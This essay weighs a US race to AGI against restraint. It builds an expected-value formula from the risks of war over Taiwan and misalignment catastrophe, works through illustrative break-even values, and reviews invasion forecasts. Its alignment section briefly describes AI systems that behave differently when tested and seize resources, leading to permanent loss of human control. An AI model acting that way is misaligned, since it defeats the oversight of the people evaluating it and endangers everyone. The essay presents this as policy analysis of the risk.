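# Race or Restraint on AGI: How the Verdict Depends on a Few Probabilities

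## The choice between racing and restraint

The United States and China have the world's leading artificial intelligence companies, and Americans disagree about what their government should do with their country's advantage. Some want the United States to reach artificial general intelligence before China, as fast as it can. Others want it to go slower and accept some chance that China gets there first. The dispute is partly about values and how much to fear China, but much of it depends on a few probabilities that people on both sides rarely write down.

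Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Many writers expect superintelligence soon after AGI, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build a successor that does that work better. This loop, usually called an intelligence explosion, is why people in this debate worry about gaps of a few months.

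Racing is a US policy of trying to reach AGI before China as fast as possible, accepting less time for safety work. Restraint is a US policy of going slower than the country could, and it can take very different forms. The government could slow American developers on its own, for example by making them wait six months before using a new model to build the next. It could slow them under an agreement with China, with inspections on both sides. Or it could decide not to build AGI at all. A six-month delay puts six months of US advantage at risk, while a treaty that both countries keep might sacrifice none. If the US decides not to build AGI and China does not do the same, the US leaves AGI to China.

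Most of the safety work at stake is on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended. Developers train modern systems largely by rewarding behavior that looks right, rather than writing those aims in line by line. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many different aims can produce the same behavior in training. The difference may show only in circumstances that training never covered. Tests are of limited help, because the most advanced systems can often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently when tested. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any aim, so a very capable system with the wrong aim could take over things people need, even without malice or consciousness. A misalignment catastrophe is the permanent loss of human control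 to AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

### Why Taiwan matters

AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips, and nearly all of the best ones are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing above 90 percent. One firm, TSMC, does most of that manufacturing, using designs from Nvidia, Apple and others. People often apply this figure too broadly. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026) traces the version about TSMC to an April 2024 estimate that covered only the most advanced logic chips, which process information rather than store it and are the ones that matter most for AI.

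Washington has pushed TSMC to build in Arizona, where the company's planned investment could now reach $365 billion, according to Stimson (2026), *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*. But most of TSMC's advanced production is still in Taiwan. Arizona makes about 30,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the disc on which a plant makes many chips), compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan, according to figures the analyst Handel Jones gave The New York Times, as relayed in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026). Arizona's manufacturing process is about two generations behind Taiwan's best, and its chips still go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part. A second Arizona plant should open by the third quarter of 2027, but Taiwan expects to have advanced its own process by then, which would keep the gap at about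 two generations.

The American advantage in AI depends on factories within reach of the Chinese military. For years analysts thought this protected Taiwan, as a "silicon shield", because China needed the chips too and a war would stop the supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened the shield. A country that cannot buy the best chips loses less when production stops. If China's leaders also came to believe that the United States was about to pull permanently ahead, they might see stopping production as a way to narrow the gap. A halt would hurt the United States most while Arizona's chip factories still depend on Taiwan, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect to last until at least 2030, so China would have a reason to act early. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of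 Control*, writes that if Beijing believed American firms were nearing AGI on Taiwanese chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have considered it.

These arguments are about motive, and AI would be one motive among several. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will weigh most in Beijing. They also give reasons for China's leader, Xi Jinping, to hold back, including a fragile economy, doubts about the army's readiness after its corruption scandals, and perhaps a suspicion that the talk of AGI is hype. War over Taiwan is possible whatever the United States does about AI, so only the part of that risk that racing would add is relevant to the choice. Forecasts of war are only a starting point for estimating it.

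### The case for racing

The best-known argument for racing is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It starts from the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths, and the Iraqis between 20,000 and 50,000. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, and if they worked on weapons, they could make decades of progress in a few years. A lead of one to three years in AI could then become a lead in weapons technology as large as the coalition's. Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind, because better sensors would find its submarines and mass-produced interceptors would stop its missiles.

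It then matters a great deal who gets there first, and Aschenbrenner expects China to compete hard once its leaders take AGI seriously. By 2024 China could make chips that were good enough, if not the best. It builds power plants much faster than the United States does, and it could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from badly guarded American companies. A Chinese victory might also be irreversible, because a dictator whose soldiers and police are obedient machines would have little to fear from the coups and uprisings that have always threatened dictators.

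Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously and treats it as one more reason to race. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could use part of it to make its systems safer, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, while a two-month lead would leave no time to stop and check its work. He also argues that an early treaty would not work, because either side could secretly restart its program and win within months. In his view, the United States should therefore get far ahead first and then, once China can see that it will lose, negotiate restraint on American terms by offering a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in return for safety rules.

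In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, according to Rendall and colleagues.

### The case for restraint

Rendall and colleagues answer that in a race, the United States would risk being overtaken, triggering a war or losing control of AI.

At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Nor is it clear to them that China is racing now. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington itself has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. An American sprint might create the competitor that its supporters fear. (Whether the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, depends on China's response.)

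War could start in several ways. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. And a government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might strike first. The three writers find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion would raise the pressure to strike. Taiwan's disputed status adds to all of these risks.

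They rank loss of control as the greatest danger, since it could cause human extinction and would harm everyone, including the winner of the race. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely. A race therefore rewards developers who neglect safety, draws time and money away from alignment research, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

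They also reply to Aschenbrenner directly and find his plan unclear where it matters. For it to work, China would have to do nothing while the United States pulled ahead, and then give in, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

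Proposals for restraint include a worldwide moratorium, an international agency and a single shared project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on development could hold forever, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in safety research, which they recommend the United States pursue with China where possible and alone where not. The United States would then give the results away, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. It once shared information with the Soviet Union in a similar way, about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

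### The missing probabilities

The two sides share more premises than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence could escape control and that a close race would be extremely dangerous. In *Situational Awareness*, he compares Taiwan to an imaginary 1960 Berlin that holds most of the world's uranium, and he sees "a real chance" that the last stage before AGI will unfold during a world war. He also writes that the odds of a good enough treaty "seem slim." He gives no number for either judgment. "A real chance" could mean 3 percent or 40 percent, and a policy that looks sensible at one figure may look reckless at the other.

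Rendall and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any of their three dangers. They come closest when they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That differs from the probability of any of the dangers, since people might catch and correct such a system. The survey also did not compare a world that races with one that goes slower.

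The argument depends on comparing the risks of racing with the risks of restraint. The United States could lose a race, but it could also fall behind by going slowly, and presumably more easily. The possibility of being overtaken therefore counts against racing only if restraint would make it less likely, for example because China would slow down as well. The relevant quantity is the added risk, which is the chance of a bad outcome under racing minus its chance under restraint. The added risk is probably positive for war and misalignment catastrophe, but it may well be negative for being overtaken.

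### Expected value, break-even values and cruxes

The standard way to weigh such chances is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a cyclist owns a $1,000 bicycle and can insure it against theft for $60 a year. If the chance of theft in a year is 10 percent, going without insurance costs $100 a year on average (0.10 × $1,000), so the policy is worth buying. At 2 percent, the average cost is only $20, so the policy is not worth buying. The break-even chance of theft is 6 percent, where the expected loss equals the $60 premium. In general, a break-even value is the value of one input at which two options have the same expected value while the other inputs stay fixed.

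An input is a crux when informed people disagree about it widely enough to land on both sides of its break-even value. Suppose two friends put the chance of theft at 1 percent and 4 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of four, but both are below break-even, so both friends should advise against the policy. If their estimates were 4 percent and 8 percent, they would differ only by a factor of two, but the friends should give opposite advice, and it would be worth looking up the local crime figures.

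What counts as a crux can change with the stakes. Suppose the cyclist delivers food for a living and would lose $2,000 in earnings after a theft, which the policy also covers. The possible loss is now $3,000, so the break-even chance drops to 2 percent. The friends at 4 and 8 percent now agree that the cyclist should buy the policy. The friends at 1 and 4 percent, who agreed before, now disagree about whether to buy it.

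The choice about AGI has the same structure, except that nobody offers a fixed premium. Supporters of racing can describe it as insurance against a Chinese-led future, though it raises the risks of war and misalignment catastrophe. Supporters of restraint can describe it as insurance against war and misalignment catastrophe, though it makes China more likely to reach AGI first. Both descriptions are fair, so the comparison to insurance doesn't help much in choosing a policy without numerical estimates of these risks.

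Some invented numbers illustrate how a change in one probability can reverse the answer. Suppose that racing raises the chance that the United States reaches AGI first from 70 to 90 percent, that coming first brings lasting dominance with a probability of 80 percent, and that a dominant China would impose permanent authoritarian rule on the world with a probability of 50 percent. Racing then cuts the chance of that outcome by 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 8 percentage points. Suppose also that racing adds 3 points to the chance of a misalignment catastrophe. If the two outcomes are equally bad and war is left aside, racing is the better choice. If the 50 percent is lowered to 10, the benefit shrinks to 1.6 points and restraint is better. The break-even value is just under 19 percent. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and allows that it might leave other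 countries alone, but he never says whether the probability is above or below such a threshold.

The comparison has five main inputs. The first two are the chance of war over Taiwan and the chance of nuclear escalation, meaning the use of at least one nuclear weapon in a US–China war that began without them. The chance of escalation and a judgment of how bad each kind of war would be together determine the loss from war, which is the share of the future's value that a war would destroy, averaged over conventional and nuclear war. The third input is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe. The fourth is the lead, the number of months by which China's best AI systems trail the best American ones. The fifth is the value gap, which is how much less the future is worth if China, not the United States, first builds AGI that stays under control, as a share of the American-led future's value. A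 single formula can combine all five, and the verdict is whichever policy has the higher expected value.

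## The comparison written as one formula

To compare racing with restraint by expected value, we assign a value to each possible future. A future in which the United States builds AGI first, keeps it under control and fights no war with China on the way has a value of 1, and a misalignment catastrophe has a value of 0. We value every other future relative to these two.

### Building the formula

The formula starts with who builds AGI first, leaving out war and misalignment for the moment. An American-led future is worth 1 and a Chinese-led future is worth 1 − g, where g is the value gap. If the United States is first with probability p, a policy is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − g) on average, which simplifies to 1 − g(1 − p). If p is 50 percent and g is 0.15, the policy is worth 1 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925.

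A value gap (g) of 0.15 means being indifferent between a Chinese-led future for certain and a gamble with an 85 percent chance of an American-led future and a 15 percent chance of a misalignment catastrophe. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be worse than losing control to machines needs a g above 1.

A misalignment catastrophe, which has probability m, would destroy all of this value no matter who built the system. The value survives with probability 1 − m, so the policy is now worth (1 − m)(1 − g(1 − p)).

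War is different, because people would probably still have a future afterward. Let w be the chance of a US–China war over Taiwan and L the loss from war. A war leaves 1 − L of the future's value, so on average the future keeps 1 − wL. The loss itself is an average over two kinds of war:

L = (1 − n)k_c + n·k_n

Here n is the chance of nuclear escalation once a war has started, k_c is the loss from a war that stays conventional, and k_n is the loss from one that turns nuclear. Both losses are shares of the value of the whole future, so reasonable values for them can look callously small. A war that killed millions of people might reduce that value by only 1 or 2 percent if the survivors rebuilt and their descendants lived well for many centuries. A person who cares mostly about people alive today would choose much larger values for these losses.

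Multiplying the three parts gives the full formula:

V = (1 − wL)(1 − m)(1 − g(1 − p))

Comparing the policies means calculating V twice, once with the probabilities expected under racing and once with those expected under restraint. The policy with the higher V is better. In the simplest version, w, m and p depend on the policy, while g, n, k_c and k_n do not.

The formula has no separate variable for the lead because the lead affects the result through the other variables. A long lead would keep p high even under restraint, and it could lower m if the United States used some of it for safety work, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

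Most arguments in the debate are claims about one or more of these letters. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) argues that racing would substantially raise the risk of an AI catastrophe and make nuclear conflict more likely, which would make m, w or n larger. Dung also doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the loser. If that is right, g is smaller than supporters of racing think.

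### The small-risk rule

A simpler rule gives nearly the same answer when the risks are small. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, minus wL, minus m, minus g(1 − p), plus some terms in which two or three of these quantities multiply each other. Products of small numbers are much smaller still (0.05 × 0.10 is only 0.005), so dropping them does little harm:

V ≈ 1 − wL − m − g(1 − p)

Now write Δ for the value of an input under racing minus its value under restraint. Δm, for example, is the added risk of a misalignment catastrophe. Subtracting the V for restraint from the V for racing leaves g·Δp − Δm − L·Δw, so racing wins when

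g·Δp > Δm + L·Δw

The left side is the benefit of racing, which is the increase in the chance that the United States comes first multiplied by how much coming first matters. The right side is the harm, which is the added risk of a misalignment catastrophe plus the added risk of war. The risk of war is scaled down because a war would destroy only part of the future's value.

The rule includes only the differences between the policies, because whatever they share cancels in the subtraction. A 40 percent chance of war under both policies would be terrible, but it would not be a reason to choose one over the other. Likewise, if the United States were 90 percent likely to reach AGI first under both, the benefit of racing would be zero, however bad a Chinese-led future might be.

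### An illustrative case

The round numbers in this case illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. Suppose the value gap is 0.15, the chance of nuclear escalation is 10 percent, and the losses from conventional and nuclear war are 0.02 and 0.3. The average loss from war is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.048. Suppose also that racing raises the chances of war, of a misalignment catastrophe and of the United States coming first, as follows.

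| | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war, w | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of misalignment catastrophe, m | 13% | 10% |
| Chance that the US is first, p | 85% | 50% |
| 1 − wL | 0.9928 | 0.9952 |
| 1 − m | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1 − g(1 − p) | 0.9775 | 0.925 |
| **V, the product of the three rows above** | **0.844** | **0.829** |

Racing comes out ahead by 0.0158 before rounding, which is equivalent to moving about 1.6 percentage points of probability from a misalignment catastrophe to the best future.

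The small-risk rule gives the same verdict and makes it easier to see where the margin comes from. The benefit of racing is 0.15 × 0.35, or 0.0525. The added risk of a misalignment catastrophe subtracts 0.03 from this, and the added risk of war subtracts 0.048 × 0.05, or 0.0024. Misalignment subtracts more than twelve times as much as war in this case, although racing raises the chance of war by more percentage points. The rule puts racing's margin at 0.020, which is a little too high because it includes the benefit of coming first even in futures that a misalignment catastrophe destroys.

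That error can matter a great deal when the underlying risk is large. Suppose racing still adds 3 points of risk, but the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 50 percent under restraint and 53 percent under racing. The small-risk rule favors racing by the same margin as before, but the full formula favors restraint, by 0.460 to 0.456. Racing lowers the chance that things go well from 50 to 47 percent, a relative loss of 6 percent, while the better chance of coming first makes the surviving futures only 5.7 percent more valuable. In the original case, racing lowered that chance from 90 to 87 percent, a relative loss of 3.3 percent. The verdict switches when the chance of catastrophe under restraint is about 42 percent. So a person who is very pessimistic about alignment has a reason to prefer restraint even if they think racing adds no more risk than its supporters think it does.

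The underlying chance of war matters much less. If it were 40 percent under restraint and 45 percent under racing, racing's margin would fall only from 0.0158 to 0.0155.

### Break-even values

Setting the two policies' values equal in the formula and solving for one input gives that input's break-even value. British officials make the same calculation when they appraise public spending and call the result a switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary project with benefits of £3.54 million, running costs of £958,000 and an initial investment of £2 million. Its net value would be zero if the investment cost £2.582 million, so the investment could overrun by 29 percent before the project stopped being worthwhile. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guide to appraisal, tells officials to calculate switching values for their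 preferred option as a minimum.

Let m be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe under racing. The other two factors in racing's value multiply to 0.9928 × 0.9775 = 0.9705. Racing therefore equals restraint's 0.8285 when 1 − m is 0.8285 ÷ 0.9705 = 0.854, which makes the break-even value of m 14.6 percent. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

| Input | Value in the case | Break-even value | Restraint wins if the input is |
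|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment catastrophe under racing | 13% | 14.6% | higher |
| Value gap | 0.15 | 0.10 | lower |
| Chance that the US is first under restraint | 50% | 62% | higher |
| Chance that the US is first under racing | 85% | 73% | lower |
| Chance of war under racing | 15% | 54% | higher |
| Chance of nuclear escalation | 10% | none | – |

The chance of a misalignment catastrophe is closest to its break-even value. The case assumes that racing adds 3 percentage points to this risk, and restraint becomes the better policy if racing adds more than 4.6. Racing would have to raise the chance of war from 10 percent to 54 percent for war alone to reverse the verdict. Even if a nuclear war destroyed all of the future's value (k_n = 1), the break-even chance of war under racing would be about 28 percent, nearly twice the 15 percent assumed in the case.

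Changing n, the chance that a war turns nuclear, cannot reverse the verdict in this case. Restraint wins only if the average loss from war is above about 0.40, and that average is at most 0.3, the loss if every war turns nuclear. A higher n could reverse the verdict only if nuclear war were worse than the case assumes. If nuclear war destroyed half of the future's value, the break-even chance of escalation would be 80 percent, and if it destroyed all of it, 39 percent.

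Escalation matters little here because racing adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of war. If racing raised the chance of war to 30 percent, the break-even loss from war would drop from 0.40 to about 0.10. A 30 percent chance of escalation would then be enough to reverse the verdict, with the loss from nuclear war still at 0.3.

Checking break-even values one at a time can also make a verdict look safer than it is. A 14 percent chance of a misalignment catastrophe under racing would not reverse the verdict on its own, and neither would a value gap of 0.12. Together they would, with restraint ahead by 0.842 to 0.838.

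### What the formula assumes

The formula multiplies the three parts as if the risks were independent, but a war would surely change the likelihood of a misalignment catastrophe or a Chinese victory in the race. It might destroy Taiwan's chip factories and delay AGI in both countries, or it might push generals to rely on AI systems that nobody had tested properly. The error from assuming independence is limited when the risks are small, because links between them affect only the products that the small-risk rule drops, but it can be greater when the risks are large.

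The formula can also count the same harm twice, a problem medical researchers have studied in a similar formula. Doctors sometimes have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient has the disease. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed that they treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20 percent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that this formula works only if the probability is independent of the outcomes. It fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the clot then counts in both the probability and the harm.

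The same mistake is easy to make with AGI. Many people think Chinese developers would be less careful than American ones. If so, misalignment catastrophe is more likely when China is first, and that belongs in m. The value gap covers only AGI that stays under control. Someone who allows for Chinese carelessness in m and then also raises g from 0.15 to 0.20 because of it is counting the same risk twice. In the illustrative case, this doubles racing's margin from 0.016 to 0.032.

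The formula also assumes that war, dictatorship and the loss of human control can be put on one scale, which some people reject. In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), the law professor Daniel Farber criticizes intuitive comparisons between very different goods, such as a human life and an improvement in water quality, and likens one of them to comparing "the weight of an apple with the color of an orange." Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, takes the opposing view in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). Sunstein agrees that people value different goods in different ways, but notes that they trade them off all the time, for instance when they decide how much to pay for a safer car. Using one scale makes the trade-off visible without implying that the goods are alike. Sunstein's argument seems stronger here, since any choice between racing and restraint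 trades these outcomes against one another. Farber's warning still applies to anyone who relies on a quick guess at a value gap.

The formula also assumes that either the United States or China will build AGI first. It would need a separate probability and value for a third country building it first, for a company that no government controls doing so, and for a treaty under which nobody builds AGI. The formula leaves out the other side's reasoning, which a formal model can include. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, models the race as a game in which both countries may deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off as a result.

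Each form of restraint also needs its own inputs, and racing could beat one form and lose to another. Farber worries that break-even tests encourage officials to treat a decision as all or nothing. The Department of Justice's standards to prevent prison rape easily passed their break-even test, but the department refused when several commenters asked for stronger ones. Similarly, even if racing beats one version of restraint, a milder or better designed version might beat both.

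### The objection that the numbers are invented

Many readers will object that nobody knows any of these probabilities. No country has built AGI, so there is no record of outcomes with and without a race from which to estimate them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that putting a probability on such a risk makes speculation look like measurement. The illustrative case gives their worry some support, because a change of 1.6 percentage points in the chance of a misalignment catastrophe reverses the verdict, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

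Researchers call this deep uncertainty. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant forces interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. The choice about AGI meets all three conditions. Standard cost-benefit analysis suits risks that analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has not settled on a method for catastrophes with unknown probabilities. Robert Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) warns that methods built on prediction can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

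A break-even test requires only a judgment about whether the true value is above or below the break-even point, not a precise estimate. As Farber says, someone who cannot tell whether a risk is exactly 15 percent may still be confident that it is between 10 and 20 percent. Suppose two people accept the rest of the illustrative case, but one thinks racing adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a misalignment catastrophe and the other thinks it adds 4. Both can support racing without settling their disagreement. Someone who thinks it adds at least 8 points should support restraint, and does not need to know whether the true figure is 8 or 20.

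The same approach helps with values that nobody can measure. Sunstein gives the example of a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new American cars. On most reasonable assumptions, its costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation justified it partly by benefits it could not price, including sparing parents the lifelong anguish of having killed their own child while backing up. People can ask whether those benefits are worth more than $200 million without knowing their exact value. Similarly, on the illustrative numbers, it is enough to ask whether a Chinese-led future would lose more than a tenth of the future's value, even though nobody knows exactly how much worse it would be.

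Kalra and colleagues recommend that people first test their options under many assumptions and then look for a decision they can agree on, which reverses the usual order of agreeing on assumptions and then calculating the best option. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to the Port of Los Angeles. The port could strengthen a terminal against extreme floods at its next upgrade, for an extra 1 percent of the upgrade's cost. Whether that was worthwhile depended partly on how fast polar ice would melt, for which no reliable probabilities existed.

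The researchers tested the investment under 500 combinations of assumptions, and it paid off in 173 of them. Most of those 173 shared three features: the sea rose fast and soon, the terminal stayed in use for more than 50 years, and short-term swings in sea level became larger. The researchers calculated that the port should invest if it thought these three conditions were at least 7 percent likely to occur together. Two different sets of sea-level projections gave the chance of a fast enough rise as about 14 and 16 percent. The port did not have to decide which set was right, because under either one it should invest if it expected the other two conditions to hold together at least about half the time.

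This reply has limits because the break-even value depends on the other inputs, which are also uncertain. In the illustrative case, racing can add 4.6 points to the risk of a misalignment catastrophe before restraint becomes better. If the value gap were 0.10, it could add only 3 points, and if the gap were 0.30, it could add 9.7. People who disagree about the value gap are therefore comparing their estimates of the added risk with different break-even values. They can still find out whether they disagree about facts or about values. Someone who estimates the added risk at 1 point or 15 points would reach the same verdict with any of these three value gaps, while the verdict for someone who estimates 5 points depends on which gap they choose.

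People may also be worse at placing a risk within a range than the reply suggests. Kalra and colleagues describe an annual survey that asks economists for a range that they are 90 percent sure will contain next year's growth in US output. Actual growth should have fallen outside the range in about 2 of the 18 years from 1993 to 2010, but it did so in 6, even though these were professionals predicting a familiar quantity one year ahead. Farber adds that groups of officials who share an outlook tend to dismiss disasters they have never seen, so a government that wanted to race might sincerely place the added risk on the side of the line that favors racing.

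Someone can be right that racing probably adds less risk than the break-even value and still be wrong to favor racing. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that racing adds 2 points to the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, but give a 10 percent chance that alignment under time pressure is much harder than it looks and that racing adds 30 points. Expected value depends on the average added risk, which is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 points. This is slightly above the break-even value of 4.6 points, so restraint narrowly wins. More generally, Farber points out that a small chance of harm far beyond the break-even value can outweigh a large chance of harm below it.

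A government that declines to estimate these risks still has to choose a policy, and its choice implies a view of them. Sunstein suggests that officials who cannot put bounds on a benefit should at least state the conditions under which their policy would be justified. Among people who accept the other illustrative inputs, supporters of racing would have to argue that it adds, on average, less than 4.6 percentage points to the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and opponents would have to argue that it adds more.

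## The chance of war over Taiwan if the United States races

Forecasts of war over Taiwan cover every cause, from a declaration of independence to a collision at sea. To estimate Δw, we have to start from this overall risk and then work out how much racing would add to it.

### The risk from all causes

The formula counts a war over Taiwan only if China attacks and the United States decides to fight. China could invade the island or blockade it, stopping ships and aircraft without landing troops. A blockade is easier to start and to call off. American forces might stay out of either.

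Several websites collect forecasts of whether China will invade or blockade Taiwan. On Metaculus, which pools its users' estimates, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) by November 2025, and other users had estimated the chance of a blockade. In Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 people estimated how likely an invasion is if China renounces force and if it does not. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* and Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* report prices from Polymarket, where people bet real money. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, where people bet play money, is the weakest evidence of the group.

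| Event | Deadline | Forecast made | Source | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | End of 2026 | June 2026 | Struct | 6% |
| Military clash between China and Taiwan | End of 2026 | June 2026 | Struct | 9% |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | November 2025 | casens | 10% |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | July 2026 | Orrery | 13% |
| Invasion | End of 2029 | May 2026 | Manifold | 32% |
| Invasion, if China does not renounce force | 2035 | June 2026 | Metaculus | 41% |
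| Blockade | End of 2029 | November 2025 | casens | 40% |
| Blockade | End of 2034 | November 2025 | casens | 70% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from their different deadlines. If the risk is the same every year, the two Metaculus forecasts of invasion imply a chance of 5 or 6 percent a year, and the betting prices imply about 10 percent. The prices may be too high. When a bet on an invasion costs 13 cents, a bet against it costs 87 cents and pays a dollar at the end of 2027 if none happens. If the true chance of an invasion by then were 5 percent, betting against it would earn about 9 percent on average over 17 months. That is not much more than a safe bond might pay, so few people have a reason to push the price down.

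Newer evidence also points to a lower risk for 2027. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story from October 1, reports that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, even though Xi told his military to be ready by 2027. An anti-corruption drive has reduced the commission that runs the armed forces from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses the island's separate identity, wins again, the officials expect the danger to grow.

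Urmas Hõbepappel of ICDS, an Estonian defense institute, went further in March 2026 and predicted no attack in 2028 either. In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) points to the airport, railways and industrial parks that China is building on the coast facing Taiwan, which would be odd investments for a government planning an imminent war. The purges are weaker evidence against an attack than they look. In *Surveying the Experts*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) questioned 79 China specialists and former US officials in December 2025, and only 13 percent thought the purges would keep China from using significant force in the next two years. However, the survey took place a month before Xi's most senior general was purged.

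The best-known expert surveys do not give a probability. In Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), *Welcome to 2036*, a survey for the Atlantic Council, 70 percent of 447 respondents agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. This is the share of respondents who agreed, and all of them could have agreed if each had thought an attack 55 percent likely. The share also changes more than the risk plausibly could. It fell from 70 to 50 percent in one year, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2034*, then rose to 65 and then 70. Lin and colleagues asked only about the direction of change. In their survey, 41 percent of experts thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, and 24 percent thought it was lower. Von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, reviewed a decade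 of such work and found that many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, while forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low. Both can be right, because many uses of force fall short of war.

The relevant period for the choice about AGI is roughly the next five years, from 2027 through 2031. At the Metaculus rate, the chance of an invasion in that period would be about 25 percent. Discounting 2027, as the US officials do, lowers it to about 20 percent.

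The chance that the United States would join a war over Taiwan is harder to estimate. Kafura, Jin and colleagues, in *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, found Americans more reluctant to commit forces than Taiwanese would like. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, 68 percent of the experts agreed that China saw Washington as less committed to defending Taiwan than a year before. President Trump has since held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a negotiating chip. If the United States would join half of all invasions, invasion contributes 10 percentage points to w. Suppose there is also a 25 percent chance of a blockade that never becomes an invasion, and that 8 percent of such blockades lead to fighting between American and Chinese forces. That adds 2 points, for a total of 12 percent. Other reasonable assumptions give anything from 5 to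 20 percent.

The question is how much of this total would disappear if the United States went slower on AI.

### How racing could make war more likely

The most direct route to war is a preventive attack by China, launched before the United States gains an advantage that China could never reverse. Hõbepappel's reasons for expecting peace are not very reassuring in this case. Mao sent troops to Korea in 1950, months after a civil war, and fought India in 1962, just after a famine. China was badly prepared both times, but its leaders saw an immediate threat to its security. If China's leaders saw an approaching American superintelligence as a similar threat, the disorder in their military might not deter them.

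Chinese forces could attack data centers and chip plants in the United States, or they could attack Taiwan, which is closer. Where the fighting begins makes little difference to the verdict, so w also includes a war that starts with an attack on American data centers.

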